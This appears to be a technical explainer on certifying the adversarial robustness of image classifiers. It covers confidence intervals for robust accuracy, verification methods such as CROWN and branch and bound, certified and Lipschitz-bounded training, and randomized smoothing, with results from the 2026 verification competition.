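Bunzel gives 75.28% as the top CIFAR-10 robust score, while RobustBench ranks 73.71% first. The scores differ because Bunzel used the AutoAttack column and RobustBench ranks networks by best known accuracy. Bunzel's chart captions give a range of 27–64% for CIFAR-10, which can't cover all 98 networks because the top score in the text is well above 64% and RobustBench's entries go down to 0.00%. The captions probably describe an earlier or smaller selection.

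### Sampling error

Another random set of test images would give a slightly different score. If a share p of n images survives the attacks, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

**p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )**

An accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.45 points, so its 95% confidence interval is ±2.8 points, or 67.2% to 72.8%. On 10,000 images, the interval is ±0.9 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images for ImageNet, so a gap of one or two points between networks could easily be due to chance.

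Two networks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely, because only the images on which their results differ matter. On RobustBench, the third- and fourth-place networks score 71.59% and 71.07%, a difference of 52 images. Their separate confidence intervals overlap, but if their results differ on fewer than about 700 images in total, a lead of 52 is larger than chance would normally produce.

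The formula assumes that the test images are a random sample that was not used to develop the network. Researchers have compared networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for years, so the leading scores may be slightly higher than they would be on new images.

The confidence interval doesn't account for errors that the attacks missed. An attack that misses errors on 10% of the images in one sample will miss them on about 10% of the next, so testing a million images would only narrow the interval around a score that is too high. The k-winners-take-all network scored 18.50% on 10,000 images, with an interval of about 17.7% to 19.3%, but running Square with more restarts reduced the score to 7.40%.

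The upper end of the interval is still useful because true robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack. A score of 70% on 10,000 random images is good evidence that true robust accuracy is no higher than about 70.9%. The lower end, 69.1%, applies only to accuracy under those four attacks, and true robust accuracy could be anywhere below it.

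## Proofs for a single image: interval bounds, solvers and Lipschitz limits

Finding a lower bound on true robust accuracy requires proving, for each image, that no change within the budget alters the label. Fast methods compute a lower bound on the margin that is often too low to prove anything, and exact methods can take too long to be practical, so researchers usually train networks in ways that make the proofs easier. In recent comparisons on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracies are 66.04% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. The same kind of proof seems to succeed rarely on networks with ordinary adversarial training.

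### Soundness, completeness and the cost of exact answers

A sound method never verifies a vulnerable image, but a method that rejects every image is also sound, so completeness matters too. Li and colleagues call a method complete if "not verified" always means that an adversarial example exists within the budget. With unlimited time, a sound and complete method decides every image and gives the true robust accuracy on the test set. In practice the tester sets a time limit, and any image that reaches it stays undecided.

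Most exact methods are for networks built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of these networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed adversarial example is easy, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as a large family of problems that no known method always solves quickly.

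One of those puzzles, 3-SAT, shows where the difficulty comes from. It gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks for true-or-false values that satisfy them all. To turn it into a network, make each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and make each condition a neuron. For this condition the neuron is

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the neuron for each condition outputs 1 if all three parts of the condition fail and 0 if at least one holds. These outputs add up to zero exactly when the inputs satisfy every condition. To rule out values such as 0.5, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and adds up the results. An input that makes both sums zero exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast complete verifier would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

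NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination for the largest would take about 10³⁰ runs, yet four competing tools solved all 100 puzzles. However, Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no method that is fast on every network can guarantee a certified radius of even a fixed fraction of the true one, so on some networks the radius it certifies must be far too small.

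### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to compare the main methods. Its image has two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The margin is

**m(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5**

At the original image this is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the label is correct.

Interval bounds are computed by tracking the range of every number through the network. Within the budget, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and their difference between 0 and 0.4. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this is negative, the interval bounds do not prove robustness.

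The calculation is sound but pessimistic because interval bounds discard the connection between the neurons. The sum is 0.8 only if x₁ = 0.5, and the difference is 0.4 only if x₁ = 0.7, so no single image produces both.

Linear bounds keep it. Neither neuron's input can fall below zero here, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged and the margin simplifies to

(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5

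The lowest allowed x₂ is 0.3, which gives a margin of 0.1. This proves that no change within the budget can alter the label.

FGSM lowers x₂ to 0.3 and also reaches a margin of 0.1. The failed attack alone would not rule out a better one, but the proof does, so the lowest possible margin is exactly 0.1.

Another way to certify an image uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that changing a function's input by d changes its output by at most L × d. Under the ℓ∞ norm, changing both pixel values by d can change each neuron's input by 2d, and two neurons that change by 2d in opposite directions can move the margin by 4d. Each layer therefore has a constant of 2, and multiplying the two constants gives 4, which certifies the label up to a radius of 0.3/4 = 0.075. The true radius is 0.15, because the margin 2x₂ − 0.5 reaches zero when x₂ = 0.25. The network's real constant is 2, but the layer-by-layer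 calculation, like interval bounds, combines changes that no single image can produce. Interval bounds guarantee a margin of at least 0.3 − 4ε, so they also cannot certify the label beyond 0.075.

### Linear relaxation

The exact linear calculation worked because neither neuron could switch off. If the budget is 0.14 instead, the difference x₁ − x₂ can lie anywhere from −0.08 to 0.48, so its ReLU may or may not be active. Such a neuron is called unstable, and no single straight line describes its output over the whole range.

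Linear relaxation replaces the bend with straight lines that are certain to lie above or below it. The margin subtracts this neuron's output, so a floor under the margin needs a line above the ReLU. The best one joins the two ends of the bent curve:

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.48 × (z + 0.08) / 0.56

Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of about 0.143x₁ + 1.857x₂ − 0.569. The lowest value of this bound within the budget is −0.02, so the method fails, but by much less than interval bounds, which give −0.26. The true minimum of the margin is 0.02.

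CROWN, a widely used verification method, does this for deep networks. It starts from the margin and works backwards through the layers, replacing each unstable ReLU with a line, until it has a single linear function a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b that never exceeds the margin. With an ℓ∞ budget, the lowest value of that function around the image x is

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

This takes no search, because the worst change for a linear function is known exactly, as it is for FGSM on a linear classifier.

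Where the calculation needs a line below the ReLU, it can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. Every slope in this range gives a sound bound, so the result is still valid if the adjustment stops early, though it may be weaker.

### Branch and bound

In the example with a budget of 0.14, splitting the problem into two cases removes the remaining error. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, the unstable neuron is active and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.02. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.22. These cases cover every allowed image, so the label cannot change within the budget.

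Branch and bound repeats this for larger networks. The verifier computes a floor and stops if it is above zero. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case, and computes a new floor for each. It keeps splitting any case whose floor is still below zero, unless it finds a real adversarial example. Thirty unstable neurons give up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, though good bounds eliminate most of them early. The mixed-integer solver that Tjeng and colleagues used on small networks represents the same choice with an on-off variable for each unstable neuron.

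| Method | Lowest margin at ε = 0.1 | Lowest margin at ε = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | at least −0.10 | at least −0.26 |
| Layer-by-layer Lipschitz constant | at least −0.10 | at least −0.26 |
| Linear relaxation | at least 0.10 | at least −0.02 |
| Branch and bound | at least 0.10 | at least 0.02 |
| FGSM (one altered image) | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It computes linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor and tunes their slopes. It also adjusts a second set of numbers, the β in its name, so that the bounds for the rest of the network reflect whether a neuron is assumed to be on or off. It can add constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states, and it passes some small networks to a mixed-integer solver.

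### The 2026 verification competition

In the July 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, 13 tools ran on hardware of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The main track had 3,373 tasks, which covered aircraft control and databases as well as images. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 94% of the tasks with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

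These are α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of image tasks:

| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Error found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. The shares in the table aren't certified accuracies, because the tasks aren't a random sample of images. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the first three sets. For the residual networks, it left out images that plain CROWN could verify. For the transformers, with a budget of 1/255, it also left out images that PGD could break.

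α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks on VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights, far more than exact methods could handle a few years ago. But some of those tasks let the attacker change only a single pixel, so the result doesn't show that α,β-CROWN could certify VGG-16 at a normal perturbation budget.

The competition results also give some idea of how often verifiers are unsound in practice. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT, in second and third place, gave none. The count includes invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. It also depends on what the other tools found, because the organisers reject a claimed proof only if somebody produces a valid counterexample.

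That rule matters for the transformers, where a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT had proved only 35, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. Since the α,β-CROWN team had removed the images on which PGD could find errors, a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal unsound tools, so the 200 proofs are weak evidence until another tool confirms them.

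### Training networks for proof

Certified training changes the network so that simple bounds become tighter. The basic method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes interval bounds for every training image and applies the loss to the worst scores they allow. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the rule for one layer. If the layer's inputs lie within r of a centre μ, and it multiplies them by a weight matrix W and adds b, then

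**new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W| r**

where |W| is the matrix with every minus sign removed. A ReLU simply applies to both ends of the range. In the two-input example, the pixel radius of 0.1 becomes 0.2 for both neurons and 0.4 for the margin.

IBP takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Its loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while PGD training uses a lower bound. Linear relaxations give tighter bounds than IBP, but networks trained with them have usually done worse. According to earlier work that Melis and colleagues cite, the tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

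IBP lowers clean accuracy, because keeping every interval narrow restricts what the network can learn. More recent methods therefore rely on IBP less. SABR computes intervals over a small box around an attacked image instead of the whole allowed region. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. CC-DIST and AD-CERT also train the network to match a "teacher", a network already trained adversarially. CC-DIST matches the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT matches its output probabilities.

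AD-CERT is the method that Melis and colleagues propose. Leaving out minor terms, its loss is

**(1 − w) × D + w × (IBP loss)**

D measures how far the new network's probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. The weight w was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255, so very little interval training can be enough at a small budget. When Melis and colleagues lowered w on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

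A low value of this mixed loss proves nothing, because the loss is no longer an upper bound. That doesn't weaken the certificates, since a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. Melis and colleagues compared these results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
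| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the newer methods gained about nine points of certified accuracy over plain IBP and much more clean accuracy, but at 8/255 they gained almost no certified accuracy. SortNet, which does best at 8/255, isn't a ReLU network and gets its guarantee from a Lipschitz limit.

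The newest methods differ too little to rank confidently. When Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP three times at 8/255, its certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.90 points, about twice the gap between MTL-IBP and AD-CERT in the table. Tuning also matters. In Melis and colleagues' direct comparison at 2/255, AD-CERT beat CC-DIST by 5.40 points, but CC-DIST's published score is only 0.48 points lower than AD-CERT's. Ladner and colleagues also list a network trained with the older MTL-IBP that reaches 66.04% certified and 83.54% clean accuracy at 2/255, both higher than AD-CERT's. Another of their MTL-IBP networks has 28.35% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet at 1/255, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT.

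### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, a certificate costs almost nothing. Brau and colleagues give the general theorem. For a network whose vector of scores has constant L under the ℓ2 norm, no change shorter than

**(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)**

can alter the label. The √2 appears because one score can rise while another falls. If the vector of scores moves by a distance d, the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 × d. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each score can move by the full d, so the factor is 2. The two-input example needed no factor because its constant applied to the margin itself.

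Suppose a network with L = 1 gives "dog" 7.1 and "wolf" 5.6. The certified radius is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. Computing it takes one run of the network and requires no attack, solver or correct label. By comparison, Melis and colleagues took about three days on part of a graphics processor to verify the AD-CERT network on CIFAR-10, and that run covered only the 2/255 budget.

It is hard to make L small without making the network useless. Almost every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves it unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit that is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the limit is 2²⁰, or about a million, and a margin of 1.5 then certifies a radius of only about one millionth. The usual solution is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1.

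For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the ℓ2 constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Dividing the matrix by that factor reduces the constant to 1, but signals in other directions may then shrink in every layer, leaving small margins at the output. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector.

Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal. Some methods train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one each time the network uses it. The Cayley transform, for example, turns a matrix A whose transpose is −A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), where I is the identity matrix. Inverting matrices is slow, especially for convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image. Other methods scale the weights so that they become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, or estimate each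 block's Lipschitz constant and penalise large values.

### LipNeXt

These costs had kept most Lipschitz-bounded networks below about 100 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to two billion weights by updating the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies the current matrix by one very close to the identity, which a few terms of a series approximate well. Small errors build up, so once per pass through the training images the software replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The finished layers are orthogonal apart from rounding errors.

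LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter applied to a single channel, with the image edges wrapped round, preserves lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels. Its non-linear step takes the absolute value of some channels, which doesn't change the length of the signal.

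All of the following budgets are ℓ2:

| Images | Weights | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
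| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for the larger budget | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These are the highest deterministic results in the comparisons by Hu and colleagues. Deterministic results exclude those from randomized smoothing, whose certificates hold with a stated confidence.

Much of LipNeXt's improvement comes from its size. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 8 points on ImageNet at a radius of 1, but the earlier network they compared against had 51 million weights, about a fortieth as many as LipNeXt. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads the best earlier result, 40.7%, by half a point. That earlier network had 86 million weights and used extra generated images, which LipNeXt did not. The design seems to help somewhat on its own. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a LipNeXt network with 64 million weights had 59.2% certified accuracy at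 72/255, compared with 57.2% for the best earlier network of similar size, which had 68 million.

Making a network larger doesn't raise its certified accuracy without enough data. When Hu and colleagues quadrupled the size of that small network, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. An older design called AOL reached 49.0% at that radius, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. On 400 ImageNet classes, which provide more data, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

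The ℓ2 figures are much higher than the ℓ∞ results for certified training, but they are for budgets that are much smaller in practice. An ℓ2 radius r covers every ℓ∞ change of up to r/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a radius of 36/255 covers changes of about 0.65/255 to every value at once. That is less than one brightness step, while the usual ℓ∞ budget allows eight. The 81.7% and SortNet's 40.39% therefore measure robustness to very different sets of changes.

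SortNet limits its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm by using neurons that compute ℓ∞ distances. It leads the CIFAR-10 comparison by more than four points at 8/255 but does little better than plain IBP at 2/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it certified 18.18% of images, ten points less than AD-CERT.

### Between the proof and the attack

Melis and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds on AD-CERT's true robust accuracy. They ran AutoAttack on every correctly classified image, then tried interval bounds, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally branch and bound on the images where the attack failed, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

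| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

On MNIST at 0.1, only two of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, true robust accuracy on the test images lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. The gap is smaller at the larger budget of 8/255. One likely reason is that the 8/255 network was trained with fifty times as much weight on the IBP loss, which makes a network easier to verify.

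On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained teacher had 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% under AutoAttack, both higher than AD-CERT's, but Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. They based that figure on the first ten images, none of which they could verify within the time limit. Even if those ten were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true certified accuracy of up to about 26%. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the proved share and 72.41%, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

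Images can stay undecided because the bounds are loose, the time limit is short or the attack missed an error. The images that verifiers did settle give some idea of how common missed errors are. One competition tool, SuperSimple, searches for errors with PGD alone before trying linear bounds. It found 33 errors on the CIFAR-100 networks and 11 on a selection of 60 tasks from networks with certified training, in both cases as many as any other tool. On TinyImageNet it found 35, while Vibecheck found 39. Vibecheck therefore found at least four errors there that SuperSimple had not, and it proved 139 images safe, so about 3% of the settled images on which PGD found no error were vulnerable.

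This suggests that loose bounds explain most of the gap for ordinary networks. The evidence is indirect, because undecided images are harder than settled ones and attacks may miss more errors on them. In Tjeng and colleagues' exact results, PGD also missed many more errors at large budgets, up to nearly ten points.

PGD's success also depends on the network. SoundnessBench, another set of competition tasks, uses networks whose designers hid errors from PGD. α,β-CROWN found 45 errors there and SuperSimple found none. So on a network with masked gradients, a large gap between attack and proof results could come mainly from a weak attack.

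Giving the verifier more time can narrow the range without changing the network. Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN reached a 1,000-second limit on CIFAR-10 test images, leaving them undecided, for two networks trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255. The ordinary version had 66.04% certified accuracy and 6.58% of images undecided, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version had 60.28% certified accuracy and 14.33% undecided, so its range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may well be the more robust of the two.

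## Certificates from noisy votes: randomized smoothing

Solvers and interval bounds work through a network layer by layer, which gets harder as the network grows. Randomized smoothing uses only the labels the network outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough majority, no small change to the image can change the result. This works for a network of any size or design, and in their survey Li and colleagues listed smoothing methods as the only ones that had scaled to ImageNet. However, each certificate requires thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

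### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let F be the original network, which researchers call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier G adds separate noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and returns the class that F is then most likely to give:

**G(x) = the class c with the highest P[ F(x + noise) = c ]**

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this probability is at least p for the winning class, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

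**R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)**

can alter the label. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.25, a typical pixel value moves by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, and the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a total length of about 14, more than forty times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out the attacker's small change.

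### Why the radius holds

Suppose F labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "dog". If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it and keeps its shape. The 90% share doesn't determine which images F labels "dog", so the proof has to cover the arrangement of those images that would lose the most votes in the shift.

Some images are more common in the new cloud than in the old one and others are less common, by a factor that depends only on how far the image lies along the direction of the shift. In the worst case, the "dog" region consists of the images whose frequency falls by the largest factor, which are all those behind a flat wall at right angles to the shift. For the region to hold 90% of the original cloud, the wall must stand 1.28 × σ, or 0.32, beyond that cloud's centre.

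After the shift, the wall is only 0.32 − r from the new centre, and "dog" keeps a share of

Φ( (0.32 − r) / 0.25 )

With this arrangement of the "dog" region, the share of votes for "dog" is 81% after a shift of 0.1, 68% after a shift of 0.2, and 50% after a shift of 0.32. Any other arrangement loses fewer votes, so "dog" keeps its majority for every shift smaller than 0.32, and no other class can win.

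A two-class linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so its certified radius is the true distance to the nearest error. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so the smoothed classifier may be robust beyond R.

The full theorem also uses the runner-up's share q, and gives a radius of σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Most software ignores q and assumes the worst case, where all the remaining votes go to one rival, which gives the simple formula. For example, if a class has 40% of the votes and its strongest rival has 10%, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.13 at σ = 0.25, but the simple formula can't certify the class.

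### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it in two stages. Cohen and colleagues first label 100 noisy copies and choose the most common class. Then they draw a fresh sample, usually of 100,000 copies, because a class chosen for its high count may owe that count partly to chance. They count the votes for the chosen class in the new sample and calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the certifier abstains. Otherwise, it uses the bound in the formula for R.

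For example, if 9,100 of 10,000 copies get the label "dog", the lower bound is about 0.90 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is again about 0.32.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because n votes can't show that p is exactly 1. With an error rate of 0.001, the lower bound after n unanimous votes is 0.001^(1/n), which sets these maximum radii:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
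|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

At σ = 0.25, ten times as many votes raise the maximum certified radius from 0.80 to only 0.95. A much larger radius therefore needs more noise, which also hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 votes per image. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 57.02% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at a radius of 1. At σ = 1.0, it was 32.17% at a radius of 0.5 and 19.34% at a radius of 1.

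### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

As with LipNeXt's certificates, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√n for an image with n pixel values. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.0058, or about 1.5/255. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about a third of one brightness step (1/255).

In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius e guarantees an ℓ2 radius of e, since no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of about 0.03. Both conversions are sound, but they are so loose that a certificate is rarely useful outside its own norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Sun and colleagues' network with σ = 1.0 had a certified accuracy of 7.32%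 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, while SortNet, whose Lipschitz limit applies to the ℓ∞ norm directly, reached 40.39% at 8/255.

### Training on noise, or removing it

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary one makes too many mistakes on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a CIFAR-10 network for smoothing at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 0.8% with ordinary training and 41.4% with training on noisy images.

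Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. These are the ImageNet results:

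| Method | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57% | – | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 44% | – | – | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
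| Carlini and colleagues | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur where the radius exceeds the maximum that can be certified at that noise level. Cohen and colleagues' paper lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 0.5, but that σ is probably a misprint, because 100,000 votes at that noise level can't certify a radius beyond 1.91. Carlini and colleagues list the same result with a clean accuracy of 44%, which is the clean accuracy for σ = 1.0.

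Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so their 71.1% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.8 points, much smaller than the gain over the earlier 49%. Part of that gain comes from better classifiers trained on more data. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% for a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset and 55.7% for one trained only on CIFAR-10.

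A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues got better results from a single step. A single step leaves a blurry but mostly faithful picture, whereas many steps add realistic details that weren't in the original and sometimes turn the object into something else. The blurry pictures still differ from the photographs the classifier learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy after training the classifier on the hardest of these differences.

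Deterministic certificates on ImageNet are still far behind randomized smoothing. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt, the Lipschitz-bounded network with two billion weights, certifies 22.4% of images, while Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier certifies 54.3% with σ = 0.5.

### A noise level for each image

Some pictures stay recognisable under heavy noise and others don't, so a single σ suits few of them. Letting σ depend on the picture creates a new problem, because an attacker might change the picture slightly and so change σ. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant within the certified radius. Their method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the label. It certifies both choices, takes the smaller radius and adds the two failure probabilities. Here is how it compares on ImageNet with fixed noise levels and with Multiscale,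 an earlier method that also varies σ:

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

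The new method does fairly well over the whole range of radii with one system, though it isn't the best at any single radius. Sun and colleagues report gains of up to 20% relative to Multiscale. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, for example, certified accuracy rose from 28.46% to 34.15%, with σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ.

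### Cheaper certificates and weaker guarantees

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the 50,000 validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Several methods from 2026 shorten this time, usually by giving up part of the guarantee.

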